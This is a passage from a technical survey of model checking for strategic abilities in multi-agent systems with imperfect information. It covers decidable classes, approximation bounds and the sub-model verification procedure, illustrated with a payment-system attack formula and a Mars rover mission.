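The problem can still be decided when coalition members see different things, provided their observations form a hierarchy in which each member can tell apart any two states that a lower-ranked member can. In the Turing machine reduction, for example, the chain of look-alike plays would break if agent 1 also saw everything agent 2 sees.

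A better-informed member can also predict what a less-informed one will do under an agreed plan, because it knows everything the other has seen. Algorithms use this to eliminate members one at a time until a single-agent problem remains. Each elimination can add another exponential to the complexity.

Berthon and colleagues extended Reif and Peterson's result on ordered teams from games to all of ATL*. Their procedure evaluates the innermost strategic operators at every reachable state, marks the states where they hold with a new atom, and works outwards. For the attack formula, one round is enough and only the coalition's members have to be ordered, because the procedure merges all opponents into a single player called Nature. Model checking ATL* on this class is nonelementary.

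*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to a richer logic that refers to individual strategies. This logic attaches observations to strategies instead of agents, so a formula can describe an agent that loses a sensor partway through. An algorithm can check in linear time whether a model and formula satisfy the ordering condition.

Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard showed that the hierarchy may depend on what members can infer from their whole history, and that it may change during play. It may also lapse for a while, provided it always returns and every member can tell whether the goal has been met. This last case covers the attack formula if every member notices a breach.

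Recent work on hyperproperties, requirements that compare several runs of a system, relies on the same class. The games in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* have ordered observations by construction. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) states that a team that can win a game with ordered observations can do so with finite memory.

In practice, a hierarchy requires nested access rights, as when a supervisor can read everything its worker reads. Two workers with separate inboxes satisfy this condition only if one of them can read both inboxes.

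### Public actions

Belardinelli and colleagues allow unordered observations and restrict the actions instead. In their models, all agents see all actions. Formally, if agent a cannot tell s from s′, and the agents choose different joint actions J and J′ in the two states, then a can tell the resulting states apart:

if s ~a s′ and J ≠ J′, then not δ(s, J) ~a δ(s′, J′).

Two histories can therefore look alike to an agent only if they contain the same sequence of joint actions. The agent can be uncertain only about the starting state, and this uncertainty can shrink during play but never grow, so the models allow several starting states, such as the possible deals in a card game. Bridge, poker, Battleships and some auctions have this form. Model checking ATL* on this class is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is with perfect information and recall.

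The choice between objective and subjective ability matters for the attack formula. Two different histories from the same starting state never look alike, so the coalition can follow any perfect-information strategy from the actual start without breaking uniformity. The formula therefore has the same truth value under objective ability as under perfect information. Subjective ability requires one strategy that works for every deal the coalition considers possible. The method of Belardinelli and colleagues handles both kinds of ability.

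Under this restriction, every agent must observe every action of every other agent, including the opponents. Version 2 of the payment system violates it because the payment agent does not see which type of request the opponent submits. Private messages violate it too. *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) extends the class to allow bounded private actions.

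*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* relaxes the condition further for a chosen coalition. Members may act without seeing one another's actions, but once play has begun, an outsider who reveals something to one member must reveal it to all of them. If the members follow an agreed plan from a known starting state, they would then learn nothing new by pooling their observations. The paper applies the method to an identification protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, where the threat is an insider who colludes with an attacker.

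### Coalitions with unreliable channels

A channel between coalition members does not by itself make the problem decidable. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other everything they know in every round, where at least one of the two messages always arrives. The question is whether the pair has programs that satisfy a specification for every input, which amounts to asking whether a two-member coalition has a winning strategy. This is undecidable because a sender may not know whether its latest message arrived.

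In each round, only the first message arrives, only the second arrives, or both do, so there are 3ʳ delivery patterns after r rounds. These patterns form a line in which any two neighbours look the same to one of the processes, much like the plays that made up the Turing machine's tape. The reduction stores counters of unlimited size in this line.

The problem becomes decidable if the rules for message delivery break the line into pieces of bounded size. Bollig and colleagues proved that this is the only decidable case for delivery rules that a finite automaton can describe. The condition holds exactly when the processes can repeatedly agree on a value within a bounded time. One process then always knows everything the other knew a fixed number of rounds earlier, though which one may change over time. The undecidability proof uses a safety requirement, not a goal of the form F, but the decidable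 class covers both.

Acknowledgements make the condition much easier to meet. In earlier work, Bérard and colleagues assumed that both processes learn at once which messages arrived. Under that assumption, the problem is decidable exactly when the number of consecutive rounds without any delivery is bounded.

### Three bounds for any model

Many systems satisfy none of these conditions. For them, a verifier can still compare four kinds of joint strategy, each more permissive than the one before:

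memoryless uniform ⊆ uniform with recall ⊆ pooled ⊆ perfect information

The attack formula is true when there is a winning uniform strategy with recall. A strategy's outcome set depends only on the actions it prescribes, so a winning strategy still wins when we count it as one of a more permissive kind. This gives two ways to exclude an attack and one way to confirm it.

The perfect-information bound comes from assuming that every coalition member sees the true state. If the coalition still cannot force a breach, no attack exists. This is because members who see everything could follow any winning joint strategy of the real coalition by ignoring the extra information, and would produce the same outcomes. Jamroga and colleagues use this bound for memoryless agents, and describe perfect-information ability as what a coalition might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".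 The fast backward computation for perfect information can check whether the coalition can force a breach under this assumption.

The pooled bound assumes that the coalition's members share their observations but see nothing else. If the pooled coalition cannot force a breach, the real coalition has no attack. To prove this, let Σ be a winning joint strategy of the real coalition, and let h and h′ be histories that the pooled coalition cannot tell apart. Then no member i can tell them apart either, so σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′) for every i, and Σ prescribes the same joint action after both. The pooled coalition can therefore follow Σ and win.

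The pooled bound excludes every attack that the perfect-information bound excludes, because a coalition that cannot win with full information cannot win with less. Computing the pooled bound takes exponential time in general, but polynomial time if at least one member's look-alike sets are small, because the pooled coalition confuses two states only if every member does.

Restricting the coalition to memoryless strategies instead gives a lower bound on what it can achieve with recall. If a memoryless uniform joint strategy forces a breach, then so does a uniform joint strategy with recall, in which each member applies its memoryless strategy to the last state of the history. When two histories look alike to member i, so do their last states, so the member takes the same action after both. The new strategy is therefore uniform, and it has the same outcomes as the memoryless one.

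*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard memoryless check as guessing a uniform strategy and testing the paths that remain. Jamroga and Knapik showed that when agents' look-alike sets have at most two states, the memoryless problem is still as hard as in the general case, but the single-agent problem with recall takes only polynomial time. For a single such agent, the exact answer with recall can therefore take less time to compute than the memoryless lower bound.

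*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) measures the complexity of the memoryless problem by the size of a compact description of the system, which practical model checkers take as input, rather than the size of the written-out model. Measured this way, the problem is complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given a solver for NEXPTIME problems. This corrects an earlier, lower classification.

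### The bounds on the payment system

An agent with perfect information can force a breach in both versions of the payment system, so the perfect-information bound doesn't rule out an attack on either. The memoryless bound doesn't confirm an attack, because a memoryless agent fails in both versions. The pooled bound is exact in both cases because pooling adds no information when the coalition has only one member. By this bound, an attack exists in version 1 but not in version 2.

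With two agents, the pooled bound can fail to rule out an attack even when none exists. Suppose we split the payment agent into a reader and a payer, who form the coalition. The reader sees what the payment agent saw in version 1, so it can tell A1 from B1, but it always has only one action available. The payer sees what the payment agent saw in version 2, so it cannot tell A1 from B1 or A2 from B2. Only the payer chooses L or R on the release screen. The states and the opponent's choices stay the same.

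The reader cannot tell the payer the request type, so the payer must choose without knowing it, like the agent in version 2, and the attack formula is false. If the two pooled their observations, the payer would know the type and could pick L after type A and R after type B.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reader and payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach forced with perfect information | yes | yes | yes |
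| Breach forced with pooled observations | yes | no | yes |
| Attack formula | true | false | false |
| Breach forced without memory | no | no | no |

Version 1 and the two-agent variant give the same three answers, although only version 1 has an attack. The bounds therefore leave some cases undecided for coalitions with several members, and the sub-models of Catta and colleagues are useful to the extent that they decide those cases.

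The variant itself can be decided another way. The reader can tell apart every pair of states that the payer can, so their observations form a hierarchy, and the algorithms for ordered observations show that the formula is false. If the payer also received, say, a one-time code that the reader could not see, neither agent would see everything the other sees, and these algorithms would no longer apply.

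### What the upper bounds exclude

The attack would become real if the variant let the reader press one of two buttons and the release screen showed which one. The payer could then work out from that single bit what to do. Modellers can easily overlook such channels, since any visible side effect of the reader's behaviour might serve as one. When the pooled bound excludes an attack, the result holds even if the members have a channel that the model omits, provided that using it changes nothing else in the system. This is because the pooled coalition already has all the information the channel could carry. The perfect-information bound is more robust because it does not depend on the look-alike relations, so it remains valid even if the modeller has underestimated what the agents can see.

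Neither upper bound excludes attacks that succeed with high probability but not with certainty. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots have to get past a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If exactly one robot crosses and the guard scans the other, the team wins. If the guard scans the robot that crosses, the team can try again. If both cross, they break and the team loses for good.

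No deterministic plan guarantees success, because a guard who knows the plan always scans the right robot. The corresponding attack formula is therefore false, even with pooled observations or perfect information. But if the robots share a source of random numbers, they can pick one of themselves at random in every round and get past the guard with probability 1.

Without shared randomness, the robots can still succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If each one independently crosses with a small probability ε in every round, the team eventually succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Brice and colleagues point out that logics which treat a coalition as a single player implicitly assume shared randomness. When strategies can be random, pooling therefore overstates what a coalition can achieve in a second way, because it gives the members coordinated random choices as well as shared observations.

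## How sub-models are built and what they preserve

Catta and colleagues remove states from the model until every coalition member can tell apart any two that remain. An ordinary perfect-information check then gives the right answer for this sub-model. This method leaves the coalition's observations unchanged, whereas the perfect-information and pooled bounds keep every state and change what the coalition can see.

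Because play can still reach the removed states, each sub-model replaces them with a single artificial state. If this state is defined pessimistically, a "true" result in the sub-model also holds in the full model, and if it is defined optimistically, a "false" result does. The construction comes from Ferrando and Malvone (2021), *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*. A shorter conference version (2023) has the same title.

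### The two definitions

Take a game model M and choose a set S′ of states to retain. The negative sub-model M⁻ has these components:

- **States:** the states in S′ and one new state s⊥, the sink.
- **Look-alike relations:** two retained states look alike to an agent in M⁻ exactly when they do in M. The sink looks like no other state.
- **Actions:** agents have their usual actions in retained states and all their actions in the sink.
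- **Transitions:** δ⁻(s, a) = δ(s, a) if that state is in S′, and δ⁻(s, a) = s⊥ otherwise. Every joint action in s⊥ leads back to s⊥.
- **Labels:** retained states keep their atoms, and no atom is true at s⊥.

The positive sub-model M⁺ differs only in its sink, s⊤, where every atom is true.

These definitions allow any choice of S′, including one with states that some agents cannot tell apart. The method only uses sets in which every agent named in a strategic operator of the formula can tell all the states apart on its own, without pooling observations with other members of its coalition. It doesn't matter which states the opponents can distinguish, because their choices need not be uniform.

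In version 1 of the payment system, the agent confuses only A2 and B2, so removing one of them is enough. Suppose we remove B2. The only transition affected is the one from B1, which now leads to the sink. The attack formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *unsafe* then has these truth values:

| State | Negative sub-model | Positive sub-model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | false | true | true |
| A1 | true | true | true |
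| B1 | false | true | true |
| A2 | true | true | true |
| U | true | true | true |
| H | false | false | false |

A result of "true" in the negative sub-model establishes that the answer is "true" at A1, A2 and U, and a result of "false" in the positive sub-model establishes that it is "false" at H. The answers at s0 and B1 remain undecided because the negative sub-model gives "false" and the positive one gives "true". From s0, the opponent can submit a type B request, which takes play into the sink. Entering the sink counts as a failure for the agent in the negative sub-model and as a breach in the positive one.

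Retaining more states never makes the approximation worse, provided the agents can still tell all the retained states apart, because each restored state replaces part of the blanket assumption represented by the sink with the system's actual behaviour.

### Truth carries over from a negative sub-model

Let ψ be a path formula without negated atoms, and suppose each member of Γ can tell all states in S′ apart. The first preservation result is:

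If ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is true at a retained state s in M⁻, then it is true at s in M.

The proof takes a winning strategy for M⁻, extends it to a uniform strategy for M, and compares the resulting plays.

**Extending the strategy.** Let Σ be a joint strategy that guarantees ψ in M⁻. It specifies what each member does after any history that stays within S′. In M, the members also need instructions for histories that pass through removed states, and these instructions must respect what each member can see. Catta and colleagues assume that a suitable uniform strategy exists and do not construct one, but the construction is short. After a history h of M, member i chooses its action as follows:

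- If h looks to i like some history h₀ that stays within S′, then i plays the action that Σ prescribes after h₀.
- If there is no such h₀, then i plays some available action, the same one for all histories that look like h.

The first rule never prescribes conflicting actions. If h₀ and h₁ both stay within S′ and both look like h, then they look like each other at every step. Since i can tell all retained states apart, h₀ and h₁ are the same history. The prescribed action is available because an agent has the same actions in states that look alike to it. If two histories look alike to i, the same rule applies to both and gives the same action. The new strategy Σ′ is therefore uniform, and it agrees with Σ on all histories within S′.

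If a play of M that starts at s and follows Σ′ never leaves S′, it is also a play of M⁻ under Σ, so ψ is true on it. If the play leaves S′, then M⁻ contains a play under Σ with the same states up to the exit, followed by s⊥ forever. We know that ψ is true on this second play and need to show that it is true on the first.

This follows because ψ has no negated atoms. It is built from atoms with "and", "or", X, U and R, so it only requires atoms to be true at certain steps, and making more atoms true cannot make it false. Up to the exit, the same atoms are true at each step of both plays. After the exit, no atoms are true in the play in M⁻. Every atom true at a step of that play is therefore also true at the same step of the play in M. So ψ is also true on the play in M, which completes the proof.

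Catta and colleagues use a slightly different argument, first showing that a path on which no atom is ever true satisfies no formula of this kind. So if a play enters the sink and still satisfies ψ, the part before the sink must already have been enough to satisfy it. For the attack formula, the play must have reached an unsafe state before it left S′. No play that enters the sink can satisfy an invariant such as G *ok*, so the coalition has to keep every play inside S′ forever.

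The result depends on the retained states being distinguishable. If we kept all seven states of version 2, the perfect-information check would wrongly imply that the agent can force a breach from s0. The strategy it finds has no uniform extension, because the first rule requires both L and R after the indistinguishable histories s0 A1 A2 and s0 B1 B2.

If we remove B1 and B2 instead, this conflict disappears. We can extend a strategy that plays L after s0 A1 A2 so that it also plays L after s0 B1 B2. In the full model, the play through B1 and B2 then ends harmlessly in H. This is consistent with the result, because the attack formula is false at s0 in this negative sub-model, where a type B request leads straight to the sink.

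The same construction works state by state for a memoryless strategy. In a removed state, a coalition member plays the action that Σ prescribes at a retained state the member cannot distinguish from it, if there is one. A memoryless winning strategy for M⁻ therefore gives a memoryless uniform one for M.

### Falsity carries over from a positive sub-model

The second preservation result concerns negative answers:

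If ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is false at a retained state s in M⁺, then it is false at s in M.

It is easiest to prove in reverse, by showing that the formula is true in M⁺ whenever it is true in M. Let Σ be a uniform joint strategy that guarantees ψ in M. In M⁺, the coalition's members follow Σ while play stays within S′ and take any action in the sink.

A play of M⁺ that never leaves S′ is also a play of M under Σ, so ψ is true on it. If a play enters the sink s⊤, the members and their opponents have just chosen a joint action that leads to a removed state in M. So M contains a play under Σ with the same states up to the exit, and ψ is true on that play. Every atom is true at s⊤, so any atom true at a step of the play in M is also true at the same step of the play in M⁺. Therefore ψ is true on the play in M⁺ too.

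In the rover model of Catta and colleagues, for example, a mechanic chooses before the mission to check the arm, the mast or the wheels. The rover does not see which, so the three resulting states look alike to it. The mechanic then either approves the component, and the mission starts, or declines, and the mission ends in an error state. One sub-model keeps only the wheels state from these three. In its positive version, the rover alone cannot guarantee that it will photograph a rock and return, because the mechanic can choose the wheels and then decline. This play never enters the sink, and the mechanic can produce it in the full model too.

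Unlike the first proof, this one does not require Σ to be uniform or the agents to distinguish the retained states, so it also holds if the coalition sees the true state of M. If ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is false in the positive sub-model, even a coalition with perfect information could not guarantee ψ in the full model. For a formula with a single operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, the perfect-information bound therefore rules out everything that a positive sub-model rules out.

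### The dual operator and nested formulas

Both results also hold for the dual operator ⟦Γ⟧, "Γ has no strategy that prevents". Ferrando and Malvone proved them for both operators in 2021 by separating the plays that enter the sink from those that do not. Their proof leaves out how a strategy passes from one model to the other, which differs from case to case:

| Formula | Truth carries over from M⁻ to M | Falsity carries over from M⁺ to M |
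|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ | extend a winning strategy from S′ to M | restrict a winning strategy from M to S′ |
| ⟦Γ⟧ψ | restrict each strategy from M to S′ | extend a preventing strategy from S′ to M |

For example, suppose ⟦Γ⟧ψ is true in M⁻, and take any uniform strategy of Γ in M. Its restriction to S′ is a strategy in M⁻, so at least one play under it satisfies ψ. As before, M contains a matching play with at least as many true atoms. Only the two cases that extend a strategy require the members of Γ to distinguish the retained states.

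When strategic operators are nested, the check starts with the innermost one and works outwards, as in the procedure for ordered observations. A new atom marks the retained states where the inner formula is true.

In a negative sub-model, the new atom appears only at states where the inner formula is true in M, though possibly not at all of them. The comparison of plays still works because it only requires the play in M to have at least as many true atoms. In a positive sub-model, the new atom appears at every state where the inner formula is true in M, and may appear at others. It must also be true at s⊤, so the algorithm adds it there explicitly.

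In the rover mission, for example, the nested formula means that the rover and the mechanic together can get the rover ready, and that from there the rover alone can take a picture and return. In the negative sub-model that keeps the state for the wheels, the inner part is true once the rover is ready. The outer part is true at the start, because the mechanic can choose the wheels and approve them. No play under this strategy enters the sink, and the formula is true in the full model as well.

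### Why negated atoms need special treatment

Neither result holds for formulas with negated atoms. Catta and colleagues show this with a model whose only agent, a1, has a single action. In state s0 only q is true, and the action leads to state s1, where only p is true. One sub-model keeps s0 and removes s1.

- In the negative sub-model, s0 leads to s⊥, where p is not true. The formula ⟨⟨a1⟩⟩X¬p is therefore true at s0. In the full model it is false, because p is true at s1.
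- In the positive sub-model, s0 leads to s⊤, where q is true. The formula ⟨⟨a1⟩⟩X¬q is therefore false at s0. In the full model it is true, because q is not true at s1.

An empty label is meant to be the most pessimistic assumption about the removed states, but it makes every negated atom true. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes the same confusion in runtime monitoring, where an atom may be absent only because nobody observed it. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) distinguishes strong and weak readings of a formula on paths that are cut short. Negating the formula switches between the two readings. Similarly, the sink s⊥ treats a cut-off play strictly and s⊤ treats it leniently, so negation turns a cautious answer into an incautious one.

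The repair has three steps:

1. Rewrite the formula so that negation applies only to atoms. For example, ¬(ψ₁ U ψ₂) becomes (¬ψ₁) R (¬ψ₂).
2. Replace each negated atom ¬p with a fresh atom np, and make np true at exactly those states of M where p is not true.
3. Build the sub-models from this relabelled version of M.

The first two steps do not change whether the formula is true in the full model. After the third, neither p nor np is true at s⊥, while both are true at s⊤. These labels would be contradictory for a real state, but they make s⊥ a pessimistic sink and s⊤ an optimistic one for both p and its negation. In the small example, ⟨⟨a1⟩⟩X np is now false at s0 in the negative sub-model, and ⟨⟨a1⟩⟩X nq is true at s0 in the positive one. These answers do not carry over to the full model, so they do not lead to a wrong conclusion.

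The relabelling has to come before we build the negative sub-model. If we added np afterwards to every state without p, s⊥ would receive np and the original error would return.

The attack formula contains no negated atoms, so it needs no relabelling. Its negation, ⟦Γ⟧G ¬*unsafe*, becomes ⟦Γ⟧G *safe*, where *safe* is the fresh atom. This formula is true at a retained state of the negative sub-model exactly when the attack formula is false at the same state of the positive sub-model. The same holds for any formula and its negation, so the second preservation result is the first applied to the negated formula.

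Sub-models have a precedent in work on incomplete designs. Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, use models in which an atom can be true, false or unknown at a state, and a check can return "true", "false" or "maybe". *Generalized Model Checking* reduces such a three-valued check to two ordinary ones, on an optimistic and a pessimistic completion of the model. The positive and negative sub-models are the corresponding completions of a model with one sink where every atom is unknown. For strategies, the agents must also be able to carry out a plan found in a completion using only what they see.

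### Removing states compared with merging them

Ordinary state abstraction also makes a model smaller, but by grouping states. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the standard form, in which every transition between two original states becomes a transition between their groups. The abstract model can reproduce every run of the original and may also have others, so if all the abstract model's runs satisfy a linear-time property, all runs of the original do too.

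Verifying strategies requires more than one set of transitions. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) uses "may" transitions, which overestimate what is possible, and "must" transitions, which underestimate it. Some earlier methods for imperfect information merge states that look alike. Ferrando and Malvone contrast these with their own method, which either keeps each state unchanged or removes it.

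The payment system shows how the two approaches lose different information. If we merge A2 and B2, action L leads from the merged state to either U or H, so we cannot use the merged model to confirm that the agent can force a breach from A2. We can confirm this using the negative sub-model without B2.

Suppose the release screen had a third action, "cancel", which led to H from both A2 and B2. The merged model would show that the agent can always bring the system to H from s0. No negative sub-model of the kind used here could show this, because each one lacks A2 or B2 and the opponent can steer play towards the missing state.

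## The verification procedure, from sub-models to the CTL* check

A sub-model settles a formula at some states and leaves it open at others, but a verifier needs an answer at the start state of the full model. Catta and colleagues look for one by generating every sub-model in which the agents named in the formula can tell all retained states apart. They then check these sub-models in turn until one yields a verdict. The input consists of a game model, an ATL* formula φ and a record of one run of the real system. The procedure has six phases:

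1. Check which parts of φ the agents can achieve with memoryless strategies.
2. Replace the negated atoms.
3. Generate the sub-models, in pairs of one negative and one positive.
4. Check the parts of φ on one pair, from the inside out.
5. Transfer the results to the full model and finish with a CTL* check.
6. If there is still no verdict, run a monitor on the recorded run.

Phases 4 to 6 repeat for each pair. The answer is ⊤ (φ is true), ⊥ (φ is false) or ? (undecided). Ferrando and Malvone's 2023 version consists of phases 2 to 5. Ferrando and Malvone (2022) introduced the monitor in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, at first without the CTL* check.

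### The rover mission

Catta and colleagues illustrate the phases with their Mars rover, whose model has two agents, the rover and a mechanic, and eleven states:

| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| sI | The mission begins | The mechanic picks the arm (s1), the mast (s2) or the wheels (s3) |
| s1, s2, s3 | The mechanic has picked a component | The mechanic approves it (s4) or declines (e1 or e2) |
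| s4 | The rover is ready, behind its ship | The rover drives left (s6) or right (s7) |
| s6, s7 | The rover is next to a rock | It takes a picture (s5 from s6, s8 from s7) or drives back (s4) |
| s5, s8 | The rover has taken a picture | It returns to s6 or s7 |
| e1, e2 | The mission has failed | Nothing changes |

The rover cannot tell s1, s2 and s3 apart. It recognises every other state, and the mechanic recognises all of them.

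The three example formulas use four atoms, slightly simplified here. *Ready* is true only at s4, and *picture* only at s5 and s8. *Camera* ("ready to take a picture") and *position* ("in position") are both true only at s6 and s7.

- φ1 = ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*ready* ∧ F(*picture* ∧ F *ready*))
- φ2 = ⟨⟨rover, mechanic⟩⟩F(*ready* ∧ ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*picture* ∧ F *ready*))
- φ3 = ⟨⟨rover, mechanic⟩⟩F(*camera* ∧ ¬*position* ∧ ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*picture* ∧ F *ready*))

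φ1 means that the rover alone can complete the mission. It is false, because the mechanic can decline. φ2 is true: the two agents can get the rover ready, and from there the rover can take a picture and return by itself. φ3 is false because no state has *camera* without *position*.

φ2 is true only if the rover has memory, because the rover needs different actions on its two visits to the same position. On the left-hand route, it takes a picture after the history sI s1 s4 s6 and drives back after sI s1 s4 s6 s5 s6. A memoryless rover would either move between s6 and s5 forever or never take a picture there, and the right-hand route has the same problem at s7. The three look-alike states have nothing to do with this need for memory.

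Catta and colleagues present these examples as cases from an undecidable class of problems, but the rover mission also belongs to a decidable class. The mechanic can tell apart every pair of states that the rover can, so their observations form a hierarchy, and the exact algorithms for such hierarchies would decide all three formulas. The example therefore explains the procedure well but does not test it on a case that other methods cannot handle.

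### The memoryless check and the negated atoms

Phase 1 works through the strategic parts of φ from the inside out. For φ2, it starts with the inner part, ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*picture* ∧ F *ready*). It tests at every state whether the rover has a memoryless uniform strategy for this goal and, if so, labels the state with a new atom. It then replaces the inner part with this atom and tests the outer part in the same way.

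The inner part of φ2 receives its memoryless label only at s5 and s8, where the rover has already taken a picture and only has to drive back. The outer part requires that label at s4, so φ2 itself receives no label anywhere.

The paper describes this phase as replacing the corresponding parts of φ with the new atoms, but the printed algorithm returns φ unchanged, so the labels have no effect on later phases. Making the replacement would cause an error here, because the inner part of φ2 is true at s4 with recall, but s4 lacks the memoryless atom, so the altered φ2 would be false. If φ contains no dual operators, a verifier can still safely return ⊤ when the start state has a label for φ itself, since a memoryless strategy already achieves φ.

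Phase 2 replaces ¬*position* in φ3 with a fresh atom, *not-position*, which is true at the nine states other than s6 and s7.

### Generating the sub-models

Phase 3 starts with the set of all states and repeats one step:

- If a set contains two states that look alike to some agent named in φ, replace it with two smaller sets, each missing one of the two states.
- If a set contains no such pair, build a negative and a positive sub-model from it.

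Both states must be in the set the algorithm is splitting. Ferrando and Malvone state this condition in their 2023 version, but the 2025 printing omits it. Taken literally, the 2025 algorithm would keep finding pairs it had already separated and never finish.

In the rover model, suppose the first split is on s1 and s2. One resulting set still contains s2 and s3, and the other still contains s1 and s3, so both need another split. This produces four sets, two of which are identical, leaving three different sub-models. Each keeps one of s1, s2 and s3 together with the other eight states.

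If every agent named in φ can tell all states apart, the only set is the full one. The procedure then skips the remaining phases and runs a perfect-information check, which gives the exact answer.

When only one of the named agents has look-alike states, there is a simple formula for the number of sub-models. That agent's look-alike relation divides the states into classes C₁, …, Cₖ. Each split removes one of two states in the same class, so no class ever becomes empty, and the splitting continues until every class has exactly one state left. Every choice of one state per class also arises. To reach a given choice, follow the branch that removes an unwanted state at each split, which is always possible because at most one of the two states is wanted. The number of different sub-models is therefore

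N = |C₁| · |C₂| · … · |Cₖ|.

This gives three sub-models for the rover, two for version 1 of the payment system and four for version 2. A model with 20 pairs of look-alike states has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sub-models. If the same 40 states formed a single class, the model would have only 40.

Catta and colleagues name full indistinguishability, where an agent cannot tell any states apart, as the worst case for this phase. The splitting loop handles this case badly because reducing a class of k states to one takes k − 1 removals with two options each, which gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ routes. But most of these routes lead to the same few results, so a program that recognises sets it has already handled can avoid much of the repetition. The number of different sub-models grows fastest when the model has many small classes.

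With several observers, the classes can overlap, and the product formula no longer applies. Suppose agent 1 cannot distinguish states a and b, and agent 2 cannot distinguish b and c. If the algorithm splits on a and b first, it produces {a, c}, {b} and {c}. The set {c} is unnecessary because {a, c} contains it. The algorithm also separates states for every agent named in φ, even one that appears only in an inner part of the formula. Adding an agent to the formula can therefore make all the sub-models smaller.

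### Checking the parts of the formula

Phase 4 takes one pair of sub-models and checks the strategic parts of φ at each retained state, again starting with the innermost. Because the named agents can distinguish all the retained states, this phase can use the algorithm for perfect information and perfect recall. When a part is true at a state, the procedure attaches an atom to that state and records whether the result came from the negative or the positive sub-model.

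For the pair that keeps s3, the wheels state, the results are:

| Formula | True in the negative sub-model at | True in the positive sub-model at |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | s4 to s8 | s4 to s8 |
| Inner part of φ2 and φ3 | s4 to s8 | s4 to s8 |
| φ2 | sI, s3, s4 to s8 | sI, s3, s4 to s8 |
| φ3 | no state | sI |

At sI, the results for φ1 and φ2 differ because the mechanic may decline in the first case and cooperates in the second.

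The last entry for φ3 differs from the account by Catta and colleagues, who find φ3 true at no retained state of either sub-model. Under their definitions, every atom is true at the positive sink, including *camera*, *not-position* and the atom for the inner part. The mechanic can move play from sI to the sink by picking the arm, so φ3 is true at sI in the positive sub-model.

### The CTL* check

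In phase 5, the procedure copies the new atoms to the corresponding states of the full model. It also makes two copies of φ. In the first, atoms from the negative sub-model replace the parts of the formula that were true at one or more retained states. In the second, atoms from the positive sub-model do the same. Some strategic operators may remain. The procedure turns them into A ("on every path") in the first copy, which gives φ_A, and into E ("on some path") in the second, which gives φ_E. A CTL* model checker then evaluates both at the start state of the full model:

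- If φ_A is true, the answer is ⊤.
- If φ_E is false, the answer is ⊥.
- Otherwise this pair of sub-models gives no verdict, and the procedure moves on.

Replacing strategies with path quantifiers is justified by two implications, which hold for every coalition Γ:

Aψ ⇒ ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ ⇒ Eψ.

**Any coalition can guarantee what holds on every path.** Suppose Aψ is true at s, meaning that ψ holds on every path from s. The coalition has at least one uniform joint strategy, since each member can choose one available action for each group of histories it cannot tell apart. All outcomes of this strategy are paths from s, so the strategy guarantees ψ.

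**A coalition cannot guarantee ψ if ψ is false on every path.** Suppose ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is true at s, and let Σ be a strategy that guarantees ψ. Every agent always has an available action, so out(s, Σ) contains at least one path. Since ψ is true on this path, Eψ is true at s. Therefore, if Eψ is false at s, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is also false there.

Catta and colleagues prove the same implications by treating A as the empty coalition and E as the full one. The implications hold because adding members to a coalition never reduces what it can guarantee.

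The dual operator ⟦Γ⟧ψ also lies between Aψ and Eψ. If ψ is true on all paths, every strategy of Γ leaves a path on which ψ is true, and if ψ is true on no path, no strategy leaves one. For nested formulas, the implications apply from the inside out. Phase 2 has removed all negations, so making an inner part true at fewer states can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, and making it true at more states can only make the formula easier to satisfy.

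Neither Aψ nor Eψ depends on what the agents can see, so the CTL* checker can work on the full model, including the states missing from the sub-models.

For φ1 and φ2, this last phase only has to check atoms at the start state. φ1 is true at s4 in both sub-models, so a single atom replaces the whole formula in each copy. The start state has neither atom, so φ_A and φ_E are both false and the answer is ⊥. φ2 also becomes a single atom in each copy, but the start state has both atoms, so the answer is ⊤.

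Path quantifiers matter only if the outermost operator remains after the replacement. In version 1 of the payment system, let *screen* be true at A2 and B2, and consider the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩XX *screen*, which means that the agent can bring the system to the release screen in exactly two steps. In the negative sub-model without B2, the formula is not true at any retained state, because the opponent can send play from s0 into the sink. The operator therefore remains and becomes A. In the full model, every path from s0 is at the release screen after two steps, so AXX *screen* is true and the answer is ⊤.

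### Labels and path quantifiers

Under the replacement rule, if the whole formula is true at one or more retained states, the answer depends only on whether the start state has the atom. Otherwise, it depends only on the path quantifiers. Because the procedure uses only one of these two kinds of evidence, it can fail to reach a verdict when the other kind would have given one.

This happens with ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *screen*, which differs from the previous example only in its temporal operator. In the negative sub-model without B2, this formula is true at A2, so the procedure replaces it with an atom. The start state lacks the atom, and the procedure never tests AF *screen*, although that formula is true. The sub-model without A2 gives the same result, and the final answer is "?".

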